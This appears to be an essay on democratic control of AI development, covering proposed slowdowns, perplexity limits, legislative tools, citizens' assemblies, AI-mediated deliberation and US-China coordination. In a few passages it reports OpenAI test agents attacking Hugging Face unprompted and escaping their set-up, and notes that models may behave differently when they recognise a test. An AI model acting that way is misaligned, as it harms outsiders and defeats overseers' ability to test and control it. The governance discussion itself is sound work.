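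Waiting to regulate AI may have had a benefit, since a law written in 2023 to control what chatbots say might have missed the AI agents that broke into other companies' computers in 2026. But waiting also made the companies harder to regulate. Kornbluh puts Anthropic's value on going public at $1.5 trillion, so a rule that halved it would now wipe out savings held by many people who had nothing to do with AI in 2023. Anthropic benefited from the delay, which is a reason to treat its account of the choice with some caution.

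Collingridge advised people to prefer decisions that are easy to correct if they turn out to be wrong, since he did not think better forecasting would solve the problem. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but not one whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) it has published, because anyone may have kept a copy. A benefits agency can test an AI system alongside its officials at little risk, but if it dismisses the officials first, going back may take years.

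### Slowing AI

Slower AI progress could give democracies more time to deliberate. On 12 September 2026, Amodei wrote that "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). The four biggest AI developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to Berkowitz (*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026). More than 1,000 employees of AI companies also signed a petition asking the US government to help pace the automated development of AI (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree*, 2026).

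Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* reports that Amodei saw little point in a slowdown in 2023. Models were then too weak to act coherently on their own or to deceive people in serious ways, so researchers could learn little from them about the dangers. He changed his mind because AI had begun to help build its own successors and because, during a test, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share code, without being asked to. He believes that spending an extra year or two studying current models could greatly reduce the risk.

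The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* describes Dario Amodei's plan. First, each developer would give outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei does not want companies to stop training models, and he thinks they should begin voluntarily because laws take time.

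The year or two that Amodei wants for research would be long enough to hold a national citizens' assembly and perhaps, if legislators moved quickly, to pass a law. Anthropic delayed its next model by at least six weeks, but six weeks would not have covered half of the French convention's sessions.

OpenAI's proposals of November would limit how capable models become. On 22 November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers agree not to pass certain levels of "perplexity" until they can understand and monitor AI's behaviour better. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gave the words that actually came next (strictly, "tokens", which can be parts of words) the probabilities p₁ to p_N, its perplexity is

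$$\left(p_1\,p_2\cdots p_N\right)^{-1/N}$$

A model that gave four successive tokens probabilities of ½, ¼, ⅛ and ¼ has a perplexity of 4, as if it had been choosing each time among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit would bar developers from going below a certain value. On 30 November OpenAI proposed using perplexity alongside other tests. It wanted the conditions for passing the first threshold to focus on whether people can still monitor what models do.

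A limit of this kind suits deliberation better than a delay because it stays in force until somebody lifts it, whereas a delay ends on a set date whether or not the public has made up its mind. But Pachocki did not specify the milestone or how to measure it, as International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) points out. A developer might also build something dangerous without exceeding the limit, for instance by giving the same model better tools.

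Many people object to a slowdown because rivals will not stop. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that President Trump rejected one, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". China's leadership dismissed Amodei's call as a "Cold War playbook".

The strength of this objection depends on what the rivals want. Suppose two developers each value a slowdown by both at 3 and a race at 1, and a developer that slows down alone gets 0. If racing ahead of a slower rival is worth 2, each would rather slow down as long as it knows the other will, so evaluators who can confirm that both have slowed may be enough to sustain a slowdown. If racing ahead is worth 4, each will race whatever the other does, and only a penalty of more than 1 would stop them. OpenAI's complaint that it paused in September without knowing whether other developers had comparable standards fits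 the first case, and Trump's remark fits the second.

Amodei proposes slowing down only as far as the American lead over China allows, and protecting that lead by restricting sales of advanced chips. Alberto thinks Chinese developers are far enough behind for this to work. However, an eight-month lead allows only eight months of delay in total. The chip restrictions make it safer for American companies to slow down alone, but they also give China a reason to refuse a joint agreement.

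Companies may not be able to coordinate a slowdown even within one country. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* notes that competition authorities might forbid it and investors might dislike it. If companies did coordinate, the main accountability problem would again be that they could privately decide to resume. A legislature could keep that decision for itself by requiring a vote before anyone lifts the limit.

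### Deciding faster

A legislature can also act sooner, and it has several ways of doing so.

A legislature can pass a broad law and let an agency fill in the details, as the EU did with the AI Act's computing threshold. Voters lose some control because they cannot dismiss the officials who decide, and they may lose more in the United States. Kornbluh, a former American ambassador to the OECD, points out that the Supreme Court has let the president fire the heads of most independent agencies at will and has told judges to stop deferring to the agencies' reading of the law. A vague AI law would therefore leave much of the decision to the president and the courts.

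Legislators can also put an expiry date on a law written in a hurry. Britain's Coronavirus Act was due to lapse after two years, and MPs could vote every six months to end its temporary powers. At the first review, in September 2020, they had 90 minutes to debate the powers and could only keep or reject them as a whole. They kept them by 330 votes to 24. An expiry date makes legislators vote again, but it doesn't ensure that they reconsider the law carefully. A minority could also make a safety rule lapse by blocking its renewal, even if most legislators still wanted it.

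A country can agree on limits to emergency powers beforehand. South Africa's constitution ends a state of emergency after 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it, for at most three months at a time. A simple majority can grant the first extension, but later ones need 60 per cent. A law on AI could similarly let a minister shut down a model at once and then require larger and larger majorities to keep it shut. The minister would still decide alone for the first three weeks. Shutting down a system that hospitals relied on could do a lot of harm in that time, so the law would also need to define an emergency.

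Kornbluh's proposal of 30 November 2026 deals with agencies that move too slowly. Congress would write companies' main duties into the statute and set deadlines for an expert agency to work out the technical standards. If the agency missed a deadline, a default rule would take effect automatically. Congress did this for hazardous waste in 1984, when it made burying certain wastes illegal from set dates unless the Environmental Protection Agency had issued standards for treating them by then. This gave companies that would normally gain from delay a reason to want the standards finished.

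For AI, the default might bar developers from releasing any model above a certain capability until standards exist. Senator Mark Kelly's plan would give federal agencies six months to write safety standards for different levels of hazard, so a default could take effect in the seventh month if the agencies missed that deadline. Voters would know to blame their representatives for a bad default, and it might well be bad, because legislators would have written it before the experts had done their work. A developer that expected the final standards to be stricter than the default would also still gain from delay.

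Kornbluh wants citizens and state attorneys general to be able to sue when the federal government does not enforce the law. This protects the rules from a president who dislikes them, but it moves some decisions to judges, and a lawsuit can easily last longer than a model stays on sale. She would also give the agency its own source of funding, which would make it harder for Congress to restrain the agency through its budget, whether out of hostility or for good reasons.

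### Landemore's three tiers

None of these methods asks the public anything. Landemore would have preferred to hold deliberations in person in as many countries as possible, but she doubts that there is time. She proposes instead to start with something fast and replace it with something better:

1. Within months, AI models would interview people around the world about what they want AI to do, what it must never do and who should govern it. Models would then draft a short statement that most people could accept.
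2. People would deliberate with one another online, with AI systems as facilitators. They would test the draft and correct the reasons that models had given for it.
3. Countries and regions would hold citizens' assemblies, and referendums where possible. A global citizens' assembly would then ratify, amend or replace the earlier text.

She would use the AI companies' own products for the interviews because nobody else can reach so many people. ChatGPT passed a billion monthly users in June 2026, and Meta and Google report similar numbers. She does not expect the final text to be enforceable in court. She compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Governments often violate the declaration, but doing so still does some harm to their reputations.

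The order of the tiers makes sense given the dilemma Collingridge described, because each tier can correct the one before it. Landemore admits that the first tier would leave out much of humanity. She replies that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and that later generations corrected the exclusion instead of discarding the constitutions. But American women waited more than 130 years for a constitutional right to vote. If the forecasts behind her plan are right, people left out of the first tier may have only a few years to make corrections.

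The first draft could also be hard to replace. If companies trained their models on it, governments cited it and the third tier then took four years, a national assembly that disagreed would be opposing a document that already looked like the world's opinion. An expiry date would help here too. The organisers could announce that the draft lapses after two years unless people who have deliberated approve it.

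### What companies have done with public input

Landemore, who advised OpenAI on its programme, argues that the companies have already shown that the first two tiers are feasible.

| Consultation | Who took part | What came of it |
|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI (Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, 2023) | About 1,000 Americans, who supplied principles for a chatbot | A test model that was less biased than the standard one in some areas; later, one principle in Claude's constitution, on disability rights |
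| AI interviews (Anthropic, 2025) | Nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries and 70 languages | A picture of how people use AI and what they hope for from it |
| Democratic Inputs to AI (OpenAI, 2023) | Ten teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants | Prototypes of ways to consult the public, which OpenAI did not expand to match its reach |
| Community Forum on virtual reality (Meta, 2022) | Nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries, in small online groups | Considered opinions about bullying and harassment |
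| Two Community Forums on generative AI (Meta, 2023 and 2024) | More than 1,000 people each time | Considered opinions about chatbots, including what they should disclose |

Anthropic's 2023 experiment is the best evidence that public input can change a model, and perhaps improve it. The company trains Claude using a list of principles called a "constitution", but a small internal team wrote the new version published in January 2026, with advice from outside experts and Claude itself. That process may seem reasonable for a technical document, but it is harder to reconcile with Amodei's discomfort at a few companies making such decisions.

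All of these exercises dealt mainly with how products should behave or what users wanted from them. The companies did not ask participants how fast AI should advance, and they kept the right to ignore what participants told them.

Brazil's Senate consults the public with simpler tools. Since 2015 it has invited citizens to send questions for witnesses at committee hearings. In 2024 people sent 69,000 questions to 440 hearings, and Noveck reports that senators responded to roughly 90 per cent of them. Staff now use AI to group similar questions and find unusual ones, and the committee chair decides which to ask. The process involves little deliberation, but it adds almost no delay because the hearings would happen anyway.

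### The Habermas Machine

In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind published experiments with a system that helps small groups find common ground. They named it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher. It works as follows:

1. Each member of the group writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many statements that might express the group's shared view.
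3. A second model predicts, from each person's opinion, how that person would rank the drafts.
4. The system combines the predicted rankings by the Schulze method, a voting rule that compares options two at a time. It picks a draft that beats all the others, if there is one, and has a way to break circles like those in votes over a budget.
5. Members rank the leading drafts themselves and criticise the winner. The system writes new drafts in response, and members vote again.

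The process took about 15 minutes per question. More than 5,000 people in Britain took part in the experiments, and they preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time. Groups were also less divided afterwards. The first statements weighted minority views roughly in proportion to their numbers, and the revised ones gave them more weight. The models were far weaker than those of 2026, so writing ability is probably no longer the main limit on such a system.

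Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, doubt that approval shows much progress, because people may approve of a statement vague enough to hide their disagreement. A clerk and the owner of a software firm could both endorse "companies that benefit from AI should help workers adapt" and still disagree about a levy. Participants in an experiment also have less reason to be stubborn than people whose money is at stake. Politicians would still have to bargain over the levy's rate, much as they do without help reaching agreement.

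### AI agents that deliberate for people

People using the Habermas Machine still have to write, read and vote. In 2026 researchers tested systems in which an AI agent does this for them.

In *HABERMOLT*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) describe a public website of this kind that they built. An agent interviews its user and keeps notes on the user's views. At intervals the user sets, the agent looks for open discussions, joins those for which it judges it has enough information, and writes an opinion. Agents may also propose joint statements. All the agents rank the proposals, and the Schulze method selects a winner from the rankings. Users can change anything their agent has written, and a weekly email invites them to check something the agent has done.

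By the time of the report, the site had 159 agents and 140 discussions. The researchers measured how similar the opinions in each discussion were, on a scale where 1 means two texts have practically the same meaning. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes averaged 0.745, compared with 0.649 for opinions that followed an interview on the topic, although there were only 33 of the latter. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same four words. Longer notes on the user did not make the opinions more distinctive. The agents seem to have fallen back on what language models usually write about a subject.

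Only 8 of the 91 people whose agents ran on the site ever corrected their agent's opinions. The others may have been satisfied, or may never have looked. The site also updates its results when nobody is present. When an agent proposes a new statement, the software places it in the middle of every other agent's ranking and announces the current winner before those agents have reconsidered. The site can therefore temporarily count a person towards a consensus on a text that neither she nor her agent has considered.

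Low and colleagues also compared ten ways of producing a joint statement. Two AI judges scored the results, so the scores are not evidence of what users thought. Agents were most likely to recognise the statements produced by the site's method as theirs, but the judges gave those statements only about 2 out of 5 for being specific enough to act on. Statements from a single model told to be specific scored about 3 to 4, but agents recognised them as theirs less often. Several specific proposals, each with the share of people who support it, would probably be more useful to a legislature than one sentence that everybody can accept.

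Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, had agents representing invented people write rules for groups of AI agents. In all 1,000 discussions, the agents reached agreement at the earliest opportunity. To give them something to disagree about, the researchers then had them divide a budget among four priorities in AI safety. They measured each agent's influence by comparing the group's final budget with the one its person had wanted. If a person wanted 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent, and the group chose 25 for each, the differences are 15, 5, 5 and 15. Half their sum is 20, so the similarity is 80 out of 100.

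In nearly 6,000 discussions, people got more of what they wanted if they told their agent to write longer messages, to be less cooperative or to ask for specific numbers. They also did better when their agent spoke later in the discussion. Instructions to argue more logically made no significant difference. Of five models, Claude Opus 5 got the best results for the people it represented and Mistral Large the worst. A process that gives everyone one agent may therefore treat people unequally if some can afford a better model or have learned to make theirs less cooperative. Organisers could require everyone to use the same model with the same limits on length, but then every agent would share that model's biases.

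In the last experiment, 746 Americans each tried three processes. In one, they joined a discussion with four AI agents. In another, an agent interviewed them and spoke in their place. In the third, a single AI interviewed them and wrote the budget alone. They rated their satisfaction at 7.6 out of 10 for direct discussion, 6.9 for speaking through an agent and 6.1 for the single AI. The paper reports that speaking through an agent closed 68 per cent of the gap between the single AI and direct discussion, based on a separate satisfaction questionnaire. On the rating out of 10, it closed a little over half. Participants considered speaking through an agent about as fair as speaking for themselves, though one complained that the agent had been "steamrolled".

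The participants never deliberated with other people, so the study cannot show whether agents are a good substitute for an assembly. When asked to imagine discussing the subject with other people, they split evenly over whether they would prefer that to sending an agent. Their preferred budgets shifted by an average of 15.4 percentage points after direct discussion and 13.9 after sending an agent. Some of this shift would probably have happened anyway, because people seldom give identical answers when asked the same question twice.

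### Whose values, whose process, whose consent

Landemore reports evidence that leading models reflect a narrower range of values than the world's population. Asking billions of people does not correct this if such a model summarises their answers. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, imagines 10,000 comments on a transport plan, of which 200 concern its effect on one immigrant neighbourhood. A summary could group these under "community impact" and still be accurate about almost everything. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, cite research finding that language models' summaries of comments systematically under-represent minority views and can change with the order in which the model reads them. Human officials also miss comments, but different officials rarely miss all the same ones.

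Organisers can reduce the problem by publishing the answers without names, running several models from different companies, and showing participants how the system classified their answers. These safeguards depend on who runs the process. If OpenAI consulted its users about limits on superintelligence, it would choose the question, own the model used to ask it and profit from some of the answers. Lazar and Manuali note that critics dismiss such projects as "democracy-washing", but prefer to judge the projects on their merits. Landemore wants the UN to convene the final assembly so that companies do not own the result, but companies would still control the first draft. A public body could instead write the questions and hold the records from the start, and pay the companies only for the use of their systems.

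It would need staff who understand those systems. Weinberg thinks most public institutions lack such staff, and compares relying on a few private suppliers to privatising the machinery of elections. Countries have long-standing international standards for monitoring elections, but no equivalent for AI in public deliberation.

Even with better institutions, an agent's agreement would differ from a person's. Suppose a clerk's agent accepts a small levy on AI companies after hearing from the agent of a software firm's owner. The clerk has heard nothing, so she has no new reason to accept the levy, and the owner has not had to tell her why he opposes a larger one. Lazar and Manuali argue that such a process loses the value of taking part and the chance to change one's mind by meeting people who disagree. Enríquez and colleagues think that deliberation is slow by nature, and that AI should make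 it easier to find information and understand others without doing people's thinking for them.

Delegating to an agent differs from letting a member of parliament agree to things on voters' behalf, though a defender of agents could compare the two because voters often don't know what was agreed. A representative serves thousands of voters, who can argue publicly about what he did and dismiss him together. An agent works for one person, who may never look at its work. If only one user in eleven ever corrects an agent, nobody else is in a position to notice the errors.

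A stronger argument for letting AI agents deliberate on people's behalf is that many people would otherwise have no say. A mother with two jobs will not spend 27 days at a convention, but her agent might at least put her concerns about school hours on record. It would be reasonable to let agents collect such concerns and let people decide what to do about them. Agents could perhaps also settle minor matters that people can easily reverse, such as the default settings of a public chatbot. But a decision to lift a limit on superintelligence might be impossible to reverse, so the mother's agent should not agree to it without her knowledge.

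## Which body should decide what, and what becomes of its advice

If a country limits how capable AI may become, someone has to choose the limit, notice when a developer crosses it, respond, and check afterwards that everyone behaved properly. *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, an essay from August 2026, divides these four tasks among assemblies of ordinary people chosen by lot, specialists and officials. Assemblies would articulate values, such as how much risk a society will bear and for what purpose, and review afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately. Specialists would diagnose technical incidents. Officials would choose the emergency response, within bounds that an assembly had helped to set in advance.

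### One incident from start to finish

The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, the code-sharing site, is a good test of this division.

The question of values arises long before such an attack. A developer learns most about a dangerous model by testing it in realistic conditions, which may mean giving it internet access and exposing strangers to some of the risk. An assembly could spend months considering how much of that risk is acceptable, and a Hugging Face user can judge this as well as an engineer. The assembly would probably produce a principle, such as that no test may endanger outsiders who have not agreed to it. A legislature would still have to define "endanger" and set a penalty, and writing law is not among the four tasks.

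Diagnosis starts as soon as somebody notices the attack. Engineers have to find out how the agents got out, what they touched and whether they still have access. An assembly would be too slow and lack the skills, and telling its members exactly how the agents got in could help other attackers. But the engineers with the best access work for the company whose conduct is in question, so outsiders, such as the resident evaluators Amodei proposed, need access too. Even they make a value judgement when they decide whether to call the attack a faulty set-up or a loss of control, because the public will worry much more about a loss of control.

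Someone must then decide within hours whether to stop the test, shut the model down or warn other sites. A minister is available at once, and voters can dismiss her government. An assembly might have agreed beforehand that she may halt any test immediately but needs parliament's consent to switch off a system that hospitals use. The Hugging Face attack shows how such limits can fail, since a rule about models on sale would not have covered one that its developer was still testing. A sensible assembly would therefore also say what the minister may do when no rule applies.

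The review would ask whether OpenAI warned Hugging Face promptly and whether the minister stayed within her bounds. An assembly suits this work because its members have no office to defend and the questions are mostly about conduct rather than code. It would need the power to summon witnesses and demand documents, which parliamentary committees and courts often have and assemblies usually lack. Organisers should draw new members for the review, because the people who wrote the bounds would otherwise be judging their own work.

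The scheme assumes that somebody has found and reported the incident. A company with good security staff may notice an intruder, but a school with an old server may not. Laws like California's, which require large developers to report serious incidents, deal with part of this problem.

The scheme also leaves open who responds when an incident crosses a border. A Kenyan minister, for example, cannot order a company in San Francisco to stop a test. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, told Goldberg in *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation* that concern about AI models hacking into websites had led the UN and Barbados to call a special summit on AI safety. In September 2026, 135 countries mentioned AI in their speeches to the General Assembly, compared with about 50 a year earlier. The summit was meant to find practical ways to cooperate, not to negotiate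 rules.

### Three ways to treat advice

An assembly that articulates values well achieves little if nobody acts on them. Uptake, meaning what the responsible authority does with a body's recommendations, varies greatly with the arrangements made beforehand.

In Ireland, voters made the final decision. In 2016 parliament set up a citizens' assembly of 99 members and a judge as chair. It first considered the Eighth Amendment, a 1983 constitutional clause that gave a fetus the same right to life as the pregnant woman. After five weekends, 64 per cent of the members voted to allow abortion for any reason, most of them with a time limit. A committee of both houses examined the report for several months and accepted only part of it, limiting abortion on request to 12 weeks. The government published a draft law along those lines before the referendum of 25 May 2018, in which 66.4 per cent voted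 to remove the amendment. Parliament passed the law in December.

Democracy Without Borders' *Why Davos attendees should be backing a Global Citizens' Assembly* says that the Irish assemblies "resulted in" referendums. This slightly overstates their role, because any change to the Irish constitution requires a referendum and parliament decides whether to propose one. Voters can also reject the proposal. A later assembly, on gender equality, wanted the constitution to oblige the state to support care. The government proposed a weaker wording, that the state would "strive" to do so, and almost 74 per cent of voters rejected it in March 2024. It is unclear whether they would have accepted the assembly's version.

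In 2019 President Macron asked the 150 members of France's climate convention, citizens chosen by lot, how to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40 per cent from their 1990 level by 2030, in a spirit of social justice. He promised to send their proposals "without filter" to parliament, to a referendum or straight into regulations. After seven long weekends they gave him 149 proposals. He immediately rejected three, including a lower motorway speed limit and a tax on dividends. He later told an interviewer that a text did not become the Bible or the Koran just because 150 citizens had written it. In February 2021 the members met and rated the government's use of their work 3.3 out of 10.

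Estimates of how many of the convention's proposals France adopted differ widely. According to *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, whose author promotes assemblies, policy now includes more than 60 per cent of them, or about 90. The French environmental news site Reporterre found that the government had taken up only about 10 per cent, or 15, unaltered by spring 2021. The two counts were made at different times and define "adopted" differently. For example, the convention wanted to end domestic flights wherever a train could make the journey in under four hours, but the law set the limit at two and a half, which in practice closed three routes. One could count that as a success or a failure. Both counts also give a compulsory renovation programme for the country's buildings the same weight as a rule on advertising.

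One problem was that Macron had promised something he could not deliver alone. The convention asked for a climate clause in Article 1 of the constitution, and he agreed to put it to a referendum. But both chambers of parliament first had to approve the same text. They could not agree on which verb to use, so the referendum never took place.

In 2019 the parliament of East Belgium, a German-speaking region of fewer than 80,000 people, created a permanent citizens' council of 24 members chosen by lot, who serve for 18 months. The council picks subjects, which have included care, inclusive schooling and housing, and convenes separate assemblies, also chosen by lot, to study them. Members of each assembly discuss their recommendations in public with the relevant parliamentary committee and minister, who must by law say which they will carry out and why they reject the rest. The same people meet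 again within a year to review progress. No recommendation has had consequences as large as the Irish vote on abortion, and a region this small has no power over the big questions about AI.

The three cases differ in subject and size as well as procedure, so they cannot show that one procedure causes more uptake. They do suggest that it matters whether the person who makes the promise has the power to keep it. A British example also suggests this. *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Davies, 2026) describes how the Department for Education commissioned classroom discussions of generative AI, which gathered the views of more than 1,000 students in six weeks. The department had asked a question that it could act on by itself, and after students stressed the importance of their relationships with teachers, it changed its standards for AI in schools. Tim Davies works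 for Connected by Data, a campaign group involved in the project, so he is not a neutral judge of it.

### Binding force and the duty to reply

Governments could avoid broken promises by making an assembly's decisions binding. The usual objection is that members chosen by lot aren't accountable to voters. Suppose an assembly requires a 90-day wait before a new AI model may help build its successor, and parliament must enact the rule. A patient who thinks the wait is causing deaths cannot vote out the assembly's members, because the assembly disbanded months ago. Voting out her representative would be pointless, because he was required to enact the rule.

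Supporters of binding assemblies can point out that judges and central bankers also make binding decisions without facing election. But judges mostly apply laws that a parliament can change, and a central bank pursues aims that a legislature gave it. An assembly that could overrule parliament on the pace of AI would have neither constraint. A referendum avoids the problem of unelected decision-makers because voters decide for themselves, but a country can hardly hold one on every technical rule.

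A duty to reply leaves the decision with people voters can vote out, but makes the advice harder for them to ignore. A legislature has to spend time on the subject, take a position and give a reason that others can examine. If the Swiss government had to reply to its assembly's proposal for a levy on AI providers, it might say that nobody can establish which job losses AI caused. An economist could then suggest a way to do so, or a rival party could campaign for a different tax.

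Ministers can get round the duty to respond with a bland answer, such as saying they share the assembly's concerns and are already working on them. A deadline and a public follow-up meeting, where members can ask exactly what will change and when, make this harder. Counting replies or adoptions is a poor way to check whether the duty works, because an assembly can raise its score by recommending what the government already planned to do.

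### Grading how far a decision has moved

In *Democratic AI is Possible*, Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025) offer a scale for measuring how far a "unilateral authority", such as a company or a government, has handed a particular decision to a democratic process. They model it on the levels of autonomy in self-driving cars. They use the example of rules on how AI systems may try to persuade people.

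| Level | Who decides the rules on persuasion |
|---|---|
| 0 | The company or government, alone |
| 1 | The authority, after a public process has given it recommendations |
| 2 | The public process, which writes complete rules that apply unless the authority amends or vetoes them by a procedure fixed beforehand |
| 3 | The public process, with no veto as long as the rules are feasible and within its remit |
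| 4 | As at level 3, and a new process starts automatically when a condition is met, such as the release of a new model |
| 5 | A system of democratic bodies that check one another and also decide when and how to hold such processes |

Macron's promise sounded like level 2 or 3, but the members got something closer to level 1. The Irish referendum on abortion was at level 4 if one counts the constitution's rule that every amendment goes to the voters, although parliament controls whether an amendment reaches them. Ovadya and colleagues apply the scale to Anthropic's 2023 experiment with public input, which informed the company's work and so arguably reached level 1.

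East Belgium doesn't fit the scale easily. Its citizens' council decides which subjects assemblies will study, a power found only at the top levels of the scale, yet parliament can reject everything the assemblies recommend. On the scale, authorities hand over the power to decide before the power to set the agenda. The opposite order might be more useful for AI, since companies and governments have mostly asked the public how products should behave and could keep avoiding the question of how fast AI should be developed.

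Ovadya and colleagues warn that a higher level is not always better, because if participants are uninformed or unrepresentative, moving up the scale binds everyone to a bad decision. They would first check the quality of the process, whether the authority can bind itself, and whether the public knows about the process and accepts it. They also allow binding decisions that expire. For example, an assembly's limit on AI could bind for two years, or until a model passes a certain test, which would reduce the harm if the members were wrong.

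### A council to choose AI's principles

In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, Kevin Frazier (2026) of the Cato Institute proposes giving the public binding power over one narrow matter. A People's AI Constitution Council of 100 randomly selected Americans, who would represent the country and serve for two years, would choose three "constitutions" for AI models, like the one Anthropic uses to train Claude. The federal government would then buy only models trained on one of the three.

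The members would spend three months learning about AI, then choose among existing draft constitutions instead of writing their own. AI companies, universities and non-profits could submit drafts, and so could any member of the public who collected 100,000 signatures. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, would screen the drafts for serious risks and report how models trained on each one behave. If AI changed so much that a constitution became inadequate, CAISI could recall the council and suggest amendments. Each new council could keep, amend or replace its predecessor's choices.

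No company would have to take part, but Frazier expects few to give up federal contracts and thinks other large buyers would come to prefer the approved models too. The council would bind the government as a customer, not the public as a whole, which partly answers the objection about accountability. A citizen who disliked all three constitutions could still use other models, except when applying for a benefit that an approved model administered.

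The council would depend heavily on the people it is meant to check. Experts from government and industry would write its training materials, and AI companies have the most money to spend on polished drafts, so all three winners might come from companies. Letting critics argue against each draft and barring the companies from preparing the briefings would help. The arrangement also assumes that a model trained on a document will follow it. CAISI's tests could reveal some failures, though a model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

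AI Frontiers' *The Government Is Choosing AI Models. Who Chooses Their Values?* suggests a more modest body that would measure how the reasoning of the government's AI models compares with the public's and help officials judge whether any difference is justified. A tax office might find, for example, that its model judges late payers more harshly than most people would, and decide whether to change or defend it. Officials would still make the decision, but they would have a specific finding to respond to. Neither plan would affect how fast companies develop AI, because the government cannot control that by choosing what to buy.

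### The stag hunt

No single country can settle that pace either. In their essay on letting the people set it, Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, describe a race among American companies inside a larger race between the United States and China. The companies' main excuse for opposing binding rules is the race with China, and they would lose that excuse if the race ended.

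Landemore and Tang compare both races to the stag hunt, a story from Jean-Jacques Rousseau. A party of hunters can catch a stag only if all of them keep to their posts, but any one of them can catch a passing hare alone. Each would rather have a share of the stag, but a hunter who expects the others to leave will take the hare. In Landemore and Tang's comparison, the stag is AI development slow enough to be safe, and the hare is the lead a country can take by racing alone.

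The table gives invented payoffs for two countries, with America's first in each cell.

| | China slows down | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **America slows down** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **America races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

America should do whatever it expects China to do, so everything depends on the probability p that it gives to China slowing down. On average America gets 3p from slowing down and 2p + (1 − p) from racing, so it should slow down only if

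$$3p>1+p,\quad\text{that is,}\quad p>\tfrac{1}{2}$$

Both governments might want the slowdown and still race because each is only 40 per cent sure that the other will slow down. The more a government fears being overtaken, the more trust it needs. If America's payoff from slowing down alone were −3 instead of 0, p, its confidence that the other government will slow down, would have to exceed 80 per cent.

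Landemore and Tang conclude that rivals need assurance more than coercion, and that assurance takes verification and a witness every side finds credible. They would give the role of witness to their global citizens' assembly. Evaluators whom AI companies bring in to judge them against the companies' own thresholds cannot reassure a foreign government. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) adds that nine of the twelve leading AI companies have set thresholds for extra caution but share no common benchmark.

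### Whether an assembly could be that witness

An assembly cannot inspect data centres, so its members would have to rely on inspectors. Suppose America thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that China is complying, and inspectors detect cheating four times in five and never raise a false alarm. If they find nothing, the chance of compliance rises to

$$\frac{0.4}{0.4+0.6\times0.2}\approx 0.77$$

A figure of 77 per cent is enough for a slowdown if the threshold is 50 per cent, but not if it is 80. An assembly that simply endorsed the inspectors' report would leave the figure unchanged. It would add something only if it sometimes caught a bad inspection, for instance by asking why the Chinese authorities had kept inspectors out of one building. Members might do that well, but so might a panel of experts from neutral countries.

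Members of an assembly could contribute more by setting the threshold that inspectors apply. The right threshold depends partly on how much risk people will accept, and neither government would want the other to set it. The assembly could also announce a breach publicly, which would do some damage to the offender's reputation.

Both governments would have to trust the assembly, however, and its membership makes that difficult. If it mirrored the world's population, about 170 of every 1,000 members would be Chinese and about 40 American, and Washington might think it was stacked against the United States. If the two countries had equal numbers, the assembly would no longer mirror humanity. American officials would also wonder whether a member from Shanghai could accuse her own government and go home safely. If she couldn't, the assembly would be of little use to Washington, because its members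 could safely criticize only the American side.

The argument also requires that both governments prefer a joint slowdown to a lead. If President Trump prefers the lead, as his remark about winning suggests, even a perfect witness would not bring about a slowdown. An assembly could perhaps make the lead less attractive by turning voters against the race, but that would put far more pressure on Washington than on Beijing.

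*The Korea Times* cites a precedent from November 2024, when the United States and China agreed not to delegate decisions about nuclear weapons to AI. That agreement shows that the two can agree when both fear the same outcome. But neither had much to gain by breaking it, whereas secretly training a better model could be very profitable. The newspaper puts the American share of the world's AI computing power at about 75 per cent and the Chinese share at 15. China might want a slowdown that let it catch up, while America would want one that preserved its lead. An assembly would have to deal with that dispute about distribution before it could build any trust between them.

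### A citizens' track at the United Nations

Existing plans are far more modest than a global assembly that referees a slowdown. The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries. Hickok, Kakkar and Pielemeier (2026), in *Advancing AI Governance through Practical, Contextualized Policy Ideas*, praise the Dialogue's inclusiveness but find a "glaring lack of clarity" about its purpose.

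On the Dialogue's opening day, a group of researchers and campaigners published a white paper calling for a citizens' track alongside it, according to the University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN* (2026). The track would link local discussions of AI around the world to the UN's meetings. In his submission to the UN, Davies asked for "docking points", fixed places on the Dialogue's agenda for hearing from a transnational civic assembly. He also wanted the track to record how public input had shaped the discussions and report back to the people who gave it, much like East Belgium's duty to reply.

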